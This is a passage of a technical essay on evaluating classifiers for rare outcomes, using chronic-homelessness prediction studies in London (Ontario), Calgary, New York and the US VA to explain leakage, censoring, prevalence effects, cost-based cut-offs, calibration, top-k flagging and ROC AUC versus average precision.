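Plain cross-entropy has the best F1 but misses almost three times as many positives as the team's custom loss. Rejecting it was reasonable because the city considered misses worse than false alarms. The evidence for choosing the custom loss over ordinary class weighting is weak. VanBerlo and colleagues call it slightly more effective, but the differences in recall and precision are smaller than the variation between test months. The team's own weighted F1, applied to the reported means, is 0.856 for the custom loss and 0.862 for class weighting. Cross-entropy has the same ROC AUC with and without class weighting, which suggests that the weighting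 mostly made the model flag more people and did little to improve its ranking of them.

### Clients who are already chronic

The words "or continuing" strongly affect the recall of 0.921. The label counts stays over a year that ends six months after the prediction, so the model's features already cover about half of that year, or 180 days. A client who slept in the shelter on all 180 days already has enough stays to be labelled positive, even if they move into a flat the next morning.

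Someone on their first night in the shelter would have to stay almost every night for the next six months to be labelled chronic. A client who arrives on 1 January and sleeps there 20 nights a month becomes chronic at the end of September. If a model flags them in mid-January, which is when the city's homeless prevention manager wanted to hear about such people, the flag counts as a false alarm because they have only about 130 stays by mid-July.

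Overall recall is an average over two groups of positives, those who are already chronic and those who are not yet. VanBerlo and colleagues do not report the groups separately. If the model found every positive client who was already chronic, its recall of 0.921 would imply the following for the rest:

| Share of positives already chronic | Recall on the others |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.84 |
| 70% | 0.74 |
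| 90% | 0.21 |

A shelter doesn't need a model to find people whose records already meet the definition. The study does not compare its model with the natural baseline, a rule that flags everyone who is chronic today.

The Calgary study by Messier and colleagues kept only new clients and gave its models data from only their first 90 days. Its logistic regression had a precision of 0.645, close to London's, but a recall of only 0.316. Messier and colleagues attribute London's higher recall to its monthly data and longer histories. London's inclusion of clients who were already chronic is another likely reason, and the two recalls are weak evidence of which city had the better model.

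The effect also occurs outside shelters. In the eviction models that *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* describes, the most predictive feature was the number of days since the tenant's last spell of homelessness. In one test period, the 100 highest-scored tenants were 31 times as likely as the others to have been homeless before. That is useful to a county deciding whom to help, but it doesn't show how well the models find tenants with no such history. An evaluation can measure this by testing only people who are outside the class on the prediction date, or by reporting results for the two groups separately.

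### Records that start late or stop early

Administrative records are cut off at both ends, which statisticians call censoring. A person who first appears in a database's opening month may have been in shelters for years, while someone who first appears in its last month has had no time to become chronically homeless and could be carelessly labeled a negative.

The Calgary records ran from July 2007 to January 2020. Messier and colleagues removed 19,967 clients whose first recorded sleep came in the first two years and 3,570 whose first sleep came in the last two, leaving 18,398 of the original 41,935. The test set therefore excludes the shelter's longest-standing users, which suits a tool for newcomers but not one meant to score everyone in the shelter.

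Two years of follow-up is also a little short for a definition that covers three years. A client who arrived in late 2017 and slowly accumulated 18 months of homelessness would still be labeled negative. Because Calgary's label covers the rest of the record, a client who arrived in 2009 had ten years to qualify, compared with little more than two for one who arrived in 2017. A fixed look-ahead, like London's six months, gives every client the same time to qualify.

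London had a similar problem at the start of its records. The team entered zero for any month in which a client had no service data. In the earliest rows, data may be missing only because the database did not exist yet, so some long-term clients probably look like new arrivals.

### People the records miss

London's label counts only nights in shelters, and VanBerlo and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out nights spent sleeping rough, on other people's couches or in healthcare institutions. The City of London notes that its database includes only people who have had contact with a city-funded provider. In the national survey reported in Housing, Infrastructure and Communities Canada's *Everyone Counts 2024* (2025), 45.3% of people were in shelters, 27.5% were in unsheltered places such as streets, vehicles and encampments, and 11.9% were staying with others because they had nowhere else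 to go. Women made up 45% of that last group and 36% of those in shelters, so shelter records do not miss men and women equally.

This gap distorts the scores in two ways. People who never use a city service have no row, so they cannot count as misses. If the records contain two thirds of the people who will become chronic, a recall of 0.92 on the records is about 0.61 in the city. Other people have a row with the wrong label. A client who spends 100 nights in a shelter and 100 in a tent is chronic under the federal rules, which count both, but has a negative label in London's data, so flagging that client lowers the model's precision.

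A confusion matrix shows neither fault because it is built from the same records. Messier and colleagues suggest that outreach teams survey rough sleepers and add them to the database. But better counting has limits. *The Datafication of Care in Public Homelessness Services* (2025), a field study of Toronto's system, found that clients were reluctant to share information and that staff used their judgement to work around the gaps. It also found that changes in client data over time limit how valid a predictive model can be.

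### Splitting by time and by person

A model should be trained on past data and tested on people and later months that are not in that data, because that is how it will be used. A random split of person-months doesn't do this. It may put a client's March row in the training data and the April row in the test data, and because the two rows are almost identical, the model can score well by matching them.

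London's moving test months avoid the most serious leakage because training rows always come earlier than test rows, but two leaks remain. The same clients appear in both the training and test data, and some training labels depend on shelter stays after the test month begins. For a test month beginning on 1 July, the latest training rows date from about the start of May, and their labels depend on stays up to November, so those labels would not have been available in July. The most recent rows with complete labels would have been those from the start of January.

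It is hard to say how much the leaks raised the scores. A logistic regression on the same rows did about as well as the neural network, and it has little capacity to memorise individuals, so the overlap between the label and the features probably raised the scores more than memorisation did. To fix the leaks, the evaluators should stop training a full look-ahead window before the test date and set aside a random group of people whose rows never enter training.

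When a live system rescores the same clients every month, a test that includes people the model has already seen is realistic for those clients. That test does not measure how well the system works for new arrivals, whom an early-warning tool exists to find, so they need their own line in the results.

Splitting by person alone doesn't test whether a model still works after changes in housing policy or in who uses a shelter. The Calgary study had one row per client and assigned clients to ten groups at random, so nobody was in both the training and test sets, but a model could be trained on people who arrived in 2017 and then tested on people who arrived in 2010. Splitting by person also requires knowing which records belong to the same person. Taib and colleagues simulated agencies that don't share records by giving each client a new identity number at every agency. With real data of that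 kind, one person could be in the training set under one number and in the test set under another.

### What became of the London tool

The city put the model into service in August 2020. A few weeks later, in an interview for Govlaunch's *London, ON uses AI to fight chronic homelessness*, the city's AI manager Matt Ross cited the recall of 92.1% and said it would probably take a year to gather good data on how the tool worked in practice. A vendor was to retrain the model annually.

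In mid-2023 Global News reported that the tool had been "working in the background" since its launch, at a cost of about $57,000 plus $1,100 a month. A deputy city manager said that over the same period the number of people experiencing homelessness had doubled, and that many more of them were chronically homeless or living outside. In CTV News' *Here's how artificial intelligence could help manage homelessness in Canada*, the city's housing stability director, Craig Cooper, said the city uses the tool but "we have nowhere to put" the people it identifies. VanBerlo and colleagues had proposed a randomised trial and a comparison with the questionnaire that caseworkers already used. None of these accounts includes results from the trial or the comparison, or a recall or precision for the live system.

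The published figures are for the shelter population of 2020 and earlier. When the population changes, precision can change even if the model recognises chronic clients as well as before.

### How precision depends on prevalence

Take N people, of whom a share π belong to the class. The model finds a share r of the πN members, which gives πrN true positives. It wrongly flags a share f of the (1 − π)N others, which gives (1 − π)fN false positives. In the ratio of true positives to everyone flagged, N cancels:

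precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

One method in the Calgary study had a recall of 0.985 and a false positive rate of 0.058 at a prevalence of 8.4%. The formula gives a precision of 0.61 for these values, which matches the figure reported in the study.

Now hold recall at 0.8 and the false positive rate at 0.05 and let only the prevalence change. For 10,000 people:

| Prevalence | In the class | Found | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
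|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,000 | 250 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| 8.4% | 840 | 672 | 458 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| 1% | 100 | 80 | 495 | 0.14 | 0.24 |

Nothing about the model differs between these rows. At 1% prevalence there are simply 99 people outside the class for every one inside it.

The formula can also give a rough forecast of precision at a new site. London's printed scores imply a false positive rate of about 0.026. If another city had the same recall and false positive rate, precision would fall from 0.65 to about 0.42 if 2% of its clients were positive, and rise to about 0.80 if 10% were.

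Such forecasts assume that r and f stay fixed, which is often false. If a city has more chronic clients because a new group of people has started sleeping outside, the model may recognise them less well. Changing the definition can also change r and f, because it moves borderline cases, which are the hardest to classify, from one class to the other. The formula accounts only for the change in prevalence, so measuring changes in r and f requires a new test.

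### Resampled test sets

A common remedy for unbalanced training data is resampling, in which the team copies members of the rare class or discards members of the common one until the classes are closer in size. This is legitimate in training, much like the class weights in the London study. Its value depends on how well the resulting model does on a proper test.

Resampling the test set changes precision and F1. It leaves recall, the false positive rate, balanced accuracy and ROC AUC about the same, provided the team samples at random within each class. The first row of the table above shows what a team would report after balancing its test data to 50%, and the second shows what a Calgary shelter would get. When a tool has a precision of 0.94 on a balanced test set, four in ten of its flags can be wrong in use, or more than eight in ten at 1% prevalence.

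If a team copies rare cases before splitting the data, copies of the same case end up in both the training and test sets, and even recall becomes unreliable. The split has to come first, and any resampling has to be confined to the training set.

If the only available test set is balanced, an evaluator can reweight it. Suppose it has 500 members of the class and 500 others, and the model finds 400 of the members and wrongly flags 25 of the others. At a true prevalence of 8.4% there are 916 non-members for every 84 members, so each non-member in the test counts as 10.9 people. The 25 false alarms become about 273, and precision is 400/673, or 0.59. This works only if the true prevalence is known and the people left out to balance the set were chosen at random. Reweighting also magnifies chance variation in the number of false alarms. With 20 false alarms instead of 25, precision would be 0.65,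 and with 30 it would be 0.55. A test set that keeps the real prevalence contains many more people from the common class, so it gives a steadier estimate of the false alarms.

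## Choosing the cut-off: caseload limits and the cost of errors

Even with the right people in the test data, precision and recall depend on where the service draws the line. Take the 1,000 shelter clients from the first example, 50 of whom became chronically homeless, and suppose the model's scores are probabilities. Lowering the cut-off in steps gives these results:

| Cut-off | Flagged | Chronic clients found | Precision | Recall | Share chronic among clients added at this step |
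|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 20 | 18 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| 0.50 | 40 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.20 | 70 | 39 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| 0.10 | 110 | 44 | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| 0.02 | 210 | 48 | 0.23 | 0.96 | 0.04 |

The second row is the original confusion matrix. The same model has a precision of 0.90 in one row and a recall of 0.96 in another. Lowering the cut-off never reduces recall, and it usually reduces precision because the clients it adds are less likely to be chronic than those already on the list.

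Most software uses a cut-off of 0.5 by default. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, a guide from the Python machine learning library scikit-learn, describes the library's fixed cut-off of 0.5 as "most certainly not ideal for most use cases". In one of its examples, for an insurance company, the best cut-off is about 0.02. When a class is rare, few people have a probability above 0.5 of being in it, so a model with accurate probabilities may flag almost nobody at that cut-off.

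A cut-off of 0.5 minimises the total number of errors, which is sensible only if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, show that accuracy also treats the two errors as equally bad. They used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and found that accuracy was the most common score at two of the conferences. The London team kept 0.5 and raised recall through its training loss instead.

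### Setting the cut-off from the cost of errors

Let c_FP be the cost of a false alarm, c_FN the cost of a miss, and p the probability that a client will become chronic. Flagging the client costs (1 − p) × c_FP on average, and not flagging costs p × c_FN. Flagging is cheaper when p × c_FN is the larger of the two, which rearranges to:

flag when p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

If a miss is as bad as four false alarms, the cut-off is 0.20. If it is as bad as nine, the cut-off is 0.10. In the table above, a cut-off of 0.10 means flagging 110 clients, because 13% of the last group added were chronic, compared with only 4% of the next group. Overall precision is then 0.40, because most of the people flagged are well above the cut-off.

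The formula comes from Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). Elkan also warns against measuring the costs from different baselines, using the example of a cost table published with a German credit dataset. The table assigns a cost of 5 to lending to a customer who defaults, 1 to refusing a good customer, and 0 to refusing a bad one. But refusing either customer has the same effect on the bank's cash, so the two refusals must have the same entry.

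A shelter can easily make the same mistake by counting all the harm an appointment would prevent as the cost of a miss. An appointment with a case manager costs a, whether or not the client needed it. If the appointment prevents harm worth b on average for someone who would otherwise become chronic, then compared with doing nothing, a false alarm loses a and a correct flag gains b − a. A miss therefore costs b − a, and the cut-off simplifies to a/b. With a = 400 and b = 1,000, the cut-off is 0.40. Entering the full 1,000 as the cost of a miss would give 0.29 and flag too many people.

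The value of b depends on whether help is available and works. If a city has no housing to offer, b is small and the cut-off rises. If it rises above 1, the best policy is to flag nobody. The harm from an error can also vary from person to person. In Elkan's example of card fraud, approving a fraudulent payment costs the amount of the payment, so the cut-off is lower for larger payments. A shelter might use a lower cut-off for clients in poor health.

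Medicine has used such cut-offs for rare outcomes. Flores and colleagues describe guidelines for tamoxifen, a drug that can prevent breast cancer. An older standard recommends it when a woman's estimated risk exceeds 1.66%, while the US Preventive Services Task Force uses 3%. By the formula above, a miss is about 59 times as bad as a false alarm under the first cut-off and about 32 times as bad under the second.

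With three or more classes, there is no single cut-off. The corresponding rule is to choose the class with the lowest expected cost, as *Misaligned by Design* (2025) also describes. Suppose a client has a 70% chance of being transitional, 15% of being episodic and 15% of being chronic. Treating a chronic client as transitional costs 10, treating an episodic client as transitional costs 3, and giving a client more help than they need costs 1. Labelling the client transitional has an expected cost of 0.15 × 3 + 0.15 × 10 = 1.95. Labelling them chronic has an expected cost of 0.85 × 1 = 0.85, so the service should treat the client as chronic rather than transitional, even though transitional is by far the most likely class.

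### Why the probabilities have to be calibrated

The cost formula works only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 10% of people with a score of 0.10 belong to the class. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) notes that when a model is overconfident, a cut-off based on costs no longer guarantees the intended error rates.

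Balancing the training data is a common cause of poor calibration. A model that learned from equal numbers of chronic and other clients gives scores that suit a population where half the people are chronic. Elkan derives a correction, which is simplest in terms of odds, p/(1 − p):

corrected odds = model's odds × (odds of the class in the real population) / (odds of the class in the training data)

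A score of 0.90 corresponds to odds of 9, and balanced training data have odds of 1. The corrected probability is 0.45 at Calgary's prevalence of 8.4%, and under 0.03 at a prevalence of 0.32%. The same correction helps when a model is used in a city with a different prevalence. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) combines it with the cost-based cut-off in a single rule.

Elkan's correction assumes that the team discarded members of the common class at random. If the team kept certain kinds of people more often than others, the scores need recalibrating on data with the real mix of cases. Elkan advises training on the data as they are and applying the cost-based cut-off afterwards, because he found that changing the balance between classes has little effect on what some standard methods learn.

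Some models rank people well but give probabilities that are too extreme. Elkan suggests finding the cut-off for these models by testing different values on real cases. Flores and colleagues point out that choosing the best cut-off this way has the same effect as recalibrating the model and then using the formula.

### Minimum recall and New York City's brief

Agencies often find it easier to agree on a target than on a cost ratio. A service might insist on finding at least 80% of future chronic clients and use the highest cut-off that does so. A child-protection agency worried about needless investigations might set a minimum precision and use the lowest cut-off that meets it.

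For New York City's 2017 brief, researchers ranked adults by their predicted risk of applying to a family shelter in 2014 and reported precision at recall targets of 10%, 20% and 50%. They chose these levels as a middle ground between flagging very few people and flagging very many. The last column below, calculated from the published counts, shows precision among only the extra people flagged at each step.

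| Recall | People to contact | Applicants among them | Precision | Precision among people added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6,275 | 4,161 | 66% | 66% |
| 20% | 15,980 | 8,323 | 52% | 43% |
| 50% | 94,625 | 20,807 | 22% | 16% |

Reporting the results this way shows managers the workload for each recall target. The last column is the one to compare with the costs. Going from 20% to 50% recall means contacting another 78,645 people, about one in six of whom would apply to a shelter. That rate might justify a letter or a phone call but not a home visit. A manager who chooses a recall target without looking at this column can commit the service to a lot of extra work for a few more cases. In the shelter example, raising recall from 0.88 to 0.96 means flagging 100 more clients to find four more cases.

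### F-beta and the judgement it contains

Another approach is to pick the cut-off that gives the highest F-beta, a version of F1 with adjustable weights:

F_β = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

The Fβ score is F1 when β = 1. A β above 1 gives more weight to recall, and a β below 1 gives more weight to precision. β is the ratio of recall to precision at which an equal small gain in either raises the score by the same amount. For F2, this happens when recall is twice precision, for example at 0.80 and 0.40. The recall weight of 4.5 in the London training loss corresponds to a β of about 2.1.

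In the shelter example, F1 is highest at a cut-off of 0.50, where it is 0.67, and F2 is highest at 0.20, where it is 0.72. To see what this implies about costs, write F-beta in terms of counts, with S for support and Q for the number of people flagged:

F_β = (1 + β²) × TP / (β² × S + Q)

Flagging one more person with probability p adds, on average, (1 + β²) × p to the numerator of F_β and 1 to its denominator, so it raises the score only if p is greater than F_β / (1 + β²). For a calibrated model, the best cut-off for F1 is therefore half the best F1. If the best F1 is 0.67, the cut-off is about 0.33, which treats a miss as twice as bad as a false alarm. If the best F1 is 0.20, the cut-off is 0.10, which treats a miss as nine times as bad. A team that maximises F1 is therefore weighting misses against false alarms by a ratio that nobody at the agency chose and that depends on how good the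 model is.

Balanced accuracy also implies a cost ratio. It gives the two classes equal weight, so each miss counts 1/π and each false alarm 1/(1 − π), where π is the prevalence. Putting these into the cost formula gives a cut-off equal to π. *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification* (2026) varied the prevalence of one dataset from 5% to 50% and found that the best cut-off for balanced accuracy moved with it. scikit-learn's tuning tool maximises balanced accuracy unless the user picks another score. At a prevalence of 1%, a team that keeps this default treats one miss as being as bad as 99 false alarms.

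### Why the cut-off needs its own data

A team that tries 99 cut-offs on the test data and reports the best result will overstate how well the model works, because the winning cut-off partly reflects chance features of the people in that data. The training data are no better, since a model's scores tend to be too confident on the cases it was trained on. The team should therefore choose the cut-off on a third set, the validation data, and then apply it unchanged to the test data.

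Musayev (2026), in *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail*, chose cut-offs on validation data and measured how F1 changed from the default cut-off of 0.5. On a well-known set of card payments, of which 0.17% were fraudulent, a random forest had an F1 of 0.861 at the default and 0.859 at the chosen cut-off. Across 45 other tasks, random forests gained 0.101 on average, the most of the four model types tested. Choosing the cut-off raised F1 in 138 of the 180 combinations of task and model type, and lowered it in 31.

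The rule for F1 explains the result on card fraud. Half of 0.861 is 0.43, and the average cut-off chosen on the validation data was 0.42, close enough to 0.5 to make little difference. The rule may also explain why Musayev found that poorly calibrated models did not gain more than well-calibrated ones, since even a perfectly calibrated model usually needs a cut-off below 0.5 to maximise F1.

| Common cases per rare case | Average gain in F1 |
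|---|---|
| Under 5 | −0.009 |
| 5 to 15 | +0.045 |
| 15 to 40 | +0.120 |
| 40 to 100 | +0.100 |
| Over 100 | +0.045 |

Musayev thinks the gain shrinks in the last row because the validation data contain too few rare cases to locate the best cut-off reliably. The gains may differ in size in public services, as 30 of the 45 tasks used artificial data and most of the others came from small standard datasets. But having too few rare cases is a problem in any setting. If a shelter sets its cut-off to reach 80% recall on 20 chronic clients, the true recall could easily be 70% or 90%. With 400 chronic clients, the true recall will probably be within four points of the target.

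### Flagging the top k

In many services, the number of staff determines the cut-off. If case managers can see 40 new clients a month, the service flags the 40 with the highest scores. Precision at k is the share of the top k who belong to the class, and recall at k is the share of the class who are in the top k. Only the order of the scores matters, so the model doesn't have to be calibrated.

Both scores have a ceiling. Suppose S people truly belong to the class. The top k cannot contain more than k of them, and it cannot contain more than S. Therefore:

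- if k is larger than S, precision at k cannot exceed S/k
- if k is smaller than S, recall at k cannot exceed k/S

In the shelter example, S is 50. If the shelter flags 110 clients, the maximum precision is 50/110, or 0.45, so the model's 0.40 is 88% of the maximum. If it flags 20, the maximum recall is 20/50, or 0.40, and the model's 0.36 is 90% of that. For both precision and recall, the score divided by its maximum equals the number of cases found divided by the smaller of k and S. A recall far below 1 at a small k may therefore reflect the caseload limit more than the model, and only more staff would raise the maximum.

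Flores and colleagues distinguish this kind of decision from one where each person can be considered separately. With a fixed k, precision at k and recall at k always rank models in the same order. They add that these measures make sense only if more than k people would benefit from being flagged. A service with spare capacity can check this by flagging only people in the top k who score at or above the cost-based cut-off. With a fixed k, the effective cut-off also changes from month to month, so a client with the same score might be flagged in a quiet month and passed over in a busy one.

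The New York brief made this type of comparison with Homebase, the city's main homelessness prevention programme. The researchers estimated that nearly 20% of Homebase recipients would have applied to a shelter within 24 months without help. In a group of the same size, drawn from the people the model ranked highest who were not receiving Homebase, 35% applied. Setting k to the size of the existing programme shows what the model could add with the same number of places, but not whether Homebase would help the higher-risk group as much as it helps its current clients.

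### First-episode homelessness among US veterans

*Predicting first-episode homelessness among US Veterans using longitudinal EHR data*, by Pandey, Yan, Yu and Tsai, reports results for patients whose predicted risk scores were in the top 1% and top 5%. The study covers 4,276,403 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) who had a health care visit in 2016. It excludes anyone with a record of homelessness in that year or the five years before, so the models could not score well by identifying people who were already homeless. Each model used 79 facts from the 2016 records, including diagnoses, clinic visits and social problems, to predict whether a patient would become homeless within 3, 6, 9 or 12 months.

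The researchers split the patients into training (92%), validation (3%) and test (5%, or 213,820 people) sets. They balanced the training set by discarding some of the patients who did not become homeless, but left the validation and test sets at the real prevalence, so the published precision does not need reweighting. Because they matched the patients they kept on gender, age and race, Elkan's simple correction would not restore accurate probabilities. This does not affect the results for the top 1% and 5%, which depend only on ranking.

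The table gives the range across the seven models in the versions that tracked changes over the year. The ceilings are calculated from the number of cases in the test data.

| Window | Prevalence | Test cases | Precision, top 1% | Ceiling | Recall, top 1% | Precision, top 5% | Ceiling | Recall, top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.32% | 686 | 3.93–4.72% | 32% | 12–15% | 1.9–2.1% | 6% | 30–33% |
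| 6 months | 0.63% | 1,341 | 7.30–8.33% | 63% | 12–13% | 3.5–3.9% | 13% | 28–31% |
| 9 months | 0.92% | 1,971 | 9.31–11.41% | 92% | 10–12% | 4.9–5.6% | 18% | 27–30% |
| 12 months | 1.19% | 2,550 | 11.65–13.80% | 100% | 10–12% | 6.3–7.1% | 24% | 26–30% |

The top 1% of the test data is 2,138 people. Only 686 people became homeless within three months, so even a perfect model would have a precision of 32%. The best model found 101 of them, a precision of 4.72%, or about 15% of the maximum. At 12 months, a perfect model could reach 100%, and the best model reached 13.80%. Precision was higher over the longer window, but not as a share of the maximum.

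The results for the top 1% do not support Pandey and colleagues' conclusion that homelessness was harder to predict over three months than over longer periods. People in that group were 12 to 15 times as likely as the average patient to become homeless within three months, and 10 to 12 times as likely within 12 months. Much of the difference in precision between the two periods comes from prevalence. The margins of error overlap, so the safest reading is that the models ranked people about equally well over both periods.

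The choice between contacting the top 1% and the top 5% depends on how many cases are among the people in between. For XGBoost, one of the best models, which combines many small decision trees, the top 1% contained 295 cases at 12 months and the top 5% contained 711. The wider group adds 416 cases among 8,553 people, or about one in 20. By the cost rule, contacting these people is worthwhile on average if reaching a veteran who is about to become homeless is worth at least 20 times the cost of a contact. The researchers suggest using the high-risk groups to decide who gets a fuller assessment, and warn that labelling someone as high-risk can cause distress and mistrust.

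The seven models were three conventional ones, two medium-sized language models that read text but do not generate it, and two large language models with eight billion parameters each, Llama-3.1-8B and OpenBioLLM-8B. For the top 1% at 12 months, the two large models had the lowest precision, 11.65% and 12.68%, while the others ranged from 13.00% to 13.80%. At three months, the large models were in the middle of the range. The margins of error are wide, so none of these differences is certain.

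This was a limited test of large language models. They received the same 79 coded facts as text, without doctors' notes, where skill with language might help most. VA privacy rules also prevented the use of larger commercial models, which would have required sending records outside the department.

The researchers also compared results across racial groups, using precision averaged over all levels of recall. At 12 months, the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups was 5.6 points for Llama, 5.9 for a random forest and 9.2 for one of the medium-sized models. But Llama had the lowest score for its worst-served group, 2.5%, compared with 5.1% for the random forest. Its smaller gap is therefore a weak reason to prefer it, especially since some groups had fewer than 30 cases in the test data.

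New York's model did far better at a similar prevalence of about 1%, with 52% precision at 20% recall. Its strongest predictors included an earlier shelter stay, which the veterans study ruled out by design. That probably explains much of the difference, though the New York researchers also had housing court and building records that the VA does not hold.

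## Scores that cover every cut-off: ROC AUC and average precision

Precision and recall are calculated at a single cut-off, and testers of a new model often do not know which cut-off the service will use. ROC AUC and average precision summarise a model's results over every possible cut-off. Both depend only on how the model ranks people, but they can give very different impressions of the same model, and researchers disagree about which to trust when the class is rare.

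### Both curves on a list of ten people

Suppose a model scores ten shelter clients, two of whom became chronically homeless. Each row below gives the results of flagging one client and everyone ranked above them.

| Rank | Score | Became chronic | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | no | 0 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | yes | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.35 | no | 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.33 |
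| 4 | 0.30 | no | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.25 | yes | 1 | 0.375 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 0.10 | no | 1 | 0.500 | 0.33 |
| 7 | 0.08 | no | 1 | 0.625 | 0.29 |
| 8 | 0.05 | no | 1 | 0.750 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.04 | no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.03 | no | 1 | 1 | 0.20 |

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall against the false positive rate. It starts at zero on both axes, where the service flags nobody. The client at rank 1 is a false alarm, so the curve moves right by 0.125 (one of the eight clients who did not become chronic). It rises by 0.5 at rank 2, moves right to 0.375 over ranks 3 and 4, then reaches a recall of 1 at rank 5 and stays there. The area under the curve is 0 × 0.125 + 0.5 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.625 = 0.75.

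Counting pairs gives the same number. Pairing each of the two chronic clients with each of the eight others makes 16 pairs. The chronic client at rank 2 is above seven of the others and the one at rank 5 is above five, so the model orders 12 of the 16 pairs correctly, or 0.75.

The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall. Recall rises only at ranks 2 and 5, by 0.5 each time. Average precision is the sum of each rise multiplied by the precision at that rank: 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.45.

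Some software instead joins the points of the curve with straight lines and measures the area underneath. *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) uses the step sum because straight lines tend to overstate the area. With very few positives, straight lines can give a smaller area than the step sum. On this list, they give 0.29. A table that reports "PR-AUC" should therefore state which method was used.

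### What a random ranking scores

A model that ranks people at random has an expected ROC AUC of 0.5, whatever the prevalence. Its average precision is close to the prevalence, because the class makes up about the same share of any randomly chosen group as it does of the whole population.

Hermary, Mejri and Aouada (2026), in *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection*, checked this with 100 runs of random predictions at each of many class mixes, from 1% to 99% positives. Mean ROC AUC stayed at about 0.5, and the baseline for the precision-recall area rose roughly in line with the share of positives. Single runs varied much more. The average upward deviation in ROC AUC reached about 0.25, so a random model could score 0.75 by luck. Theory predicts a deviation that large when the test data contain only one positive, because its rank is equally likely to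 be anywhere. With 50 chronic clients among 1,000, random rankings nearly always have a ROC AUC between 0.42 and 0.58.

Small test sets also raise the baseline for average precision. Over all possible orderings of the ten clients, average precision has a mean of 0.37, compared with a prevalence of 0.20, because a chronic client ranked first by luck contributes a precision of 1. The model's 0.45 is barely above that mean. For 50 chronic clients among 1,000, the mean for random rankings is 0.056, close to the prevalence of 0.05.

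Because the baseline moves, average precision cannot be compared across data sets with different prevalence. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) shows this with one model and two cohorts:

| | 50% positive | 5% positive |
|---|---|---|
| ROC AUC | 0.934 | 0.934 |
| Average precision | 0.918 | 0.463 |
| Baseline for average precision | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Precision at one cut-off | 94.4% | 47.2% |

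Dividing average precision by the baseline does not solve the problem. The ratio is 1.8 in the balanced cohort and 9.3 in the other, although the model ranks people equally well in both. The ratio can't exceed one divided by the prevalence, so its maximum is 2 in the balanced cohort and 20 in the other.

Average precision is also hard to compare between groups within a data set. The veterans study compared it across racial groups, but a group with more homelessness will tend to score higher even if the model ranks its members no better. Some of the gaps in that study may therefore come from differences in prevalence.

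### The usual advice for rare classes

The shelter model from the section on cut-offs ranked 1,000 clients, 50 of whom became chronic. Its ROC AUC is about 0.96 and its average precision is roughly 0.7. At a cut-off of 0.10 it raises 66 false alarms. These are 7% of the clients who did not become chronic, a small distance along the ROC curve's horizontal axis, but 60% of the people flagged.

This is the standard argument for average precision. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) says ROC AUC can be deceptive under severe imbalance for this reason. *VAE-Inf* (2026), which proposes a method for imbalanced data, traces the advice to prefer average precision to a 2015 paper by Saito and Rehmsmeier. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of detecting a rare heart condition, uses average precision as its main score because it is sensitive to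 the ranking of the highest-scored cases, which are the ones a screening tool flags. It also reports ROC AUC, and notes that a perfect ranking has an average precision of 1 at any prevalence.

Neither ROC AUC nor average precision shows the recall at the cut-off in use. The London, Ontario random forest had a ROC AUC of 0.956 but missed 83% of positives at its cut-off of 0.5. It could also have had a high average precision and missed just as many.

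### How the two scores weight false alarms

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the usual advice. Their first theorem writes both scores in the same form. Let π be the prevalence. Let t be a cut-off placed at the score of a randomly chosen member of the class, and let E mean the average over all such members. FPR(t) is the false positive rate at that cut-off, and flagged(t) is the share of all people whom the service would flag. Then:

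- ROC AUC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]
- average precision = 1 − (1 − π) × E[FPR(t) / flagged(t)]

The second formula follows from the definition of precision. Multiplying FPR(t) by 1 − π gives the false alarms as a share of all people. Dividing that by the share of people flagged gives the fraction of flags that are wrong, which is one minus precision.

On the ten-person list, the cut-offs are at ranks 2 and 5, with false positive rates of 0.125 and 0.375. Their mean is 0.25, so ROC AUC is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Average precision first divides each rate by the share flagged, 0.2 and 0.5, which gives 0.625 and 0.75. The mean of these is 0.6875, so average precision is 1 − 0.8 × 0.6875 = 0.45.

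So ROC AUC gives every false alarm the same weight, while average precision divides by the share flagged and gives more weight to false alarms near the top. A second theorem turns this into a statement about fixing mistakes. A mistake here is a member of the class ranked immediately below a non-member, and fixing it means swapping the two. The list has two such mistakes:

| List | ROC AUC | Average precision |
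|---|---|---|
| Original (chronic clients at ranks 2 and 5) | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| After swapping ranks 1 and 2 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| After swapping ranks 4 and 5 | 0.81 | 0.50 |

Each swap adds one correctly ordered pair, so both raise ROC AUC by the same amount. The swap at the top raises average precision five times as much as the other swap does. McDermott and colleagues prove that this pattern holds in general.

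They conclude that the choice depends on which mistakes matter to the service, whatever the class balance. If nobody knows how the model will be used, there is no reason to prefer fixing one mistake over another, which favours ROC AUC. If misses are much worse than false alarms, the most useful improvements move members of the class up from low in the list, and average precision gives these improvements the least credit. If false alarms are expensive and fairness between groups is not a concern, average precision fits. They also searched over 1.5 million papers and found that authors often recommend average precision for imbalanced data without a citation, or cite papers that do not argue for it.

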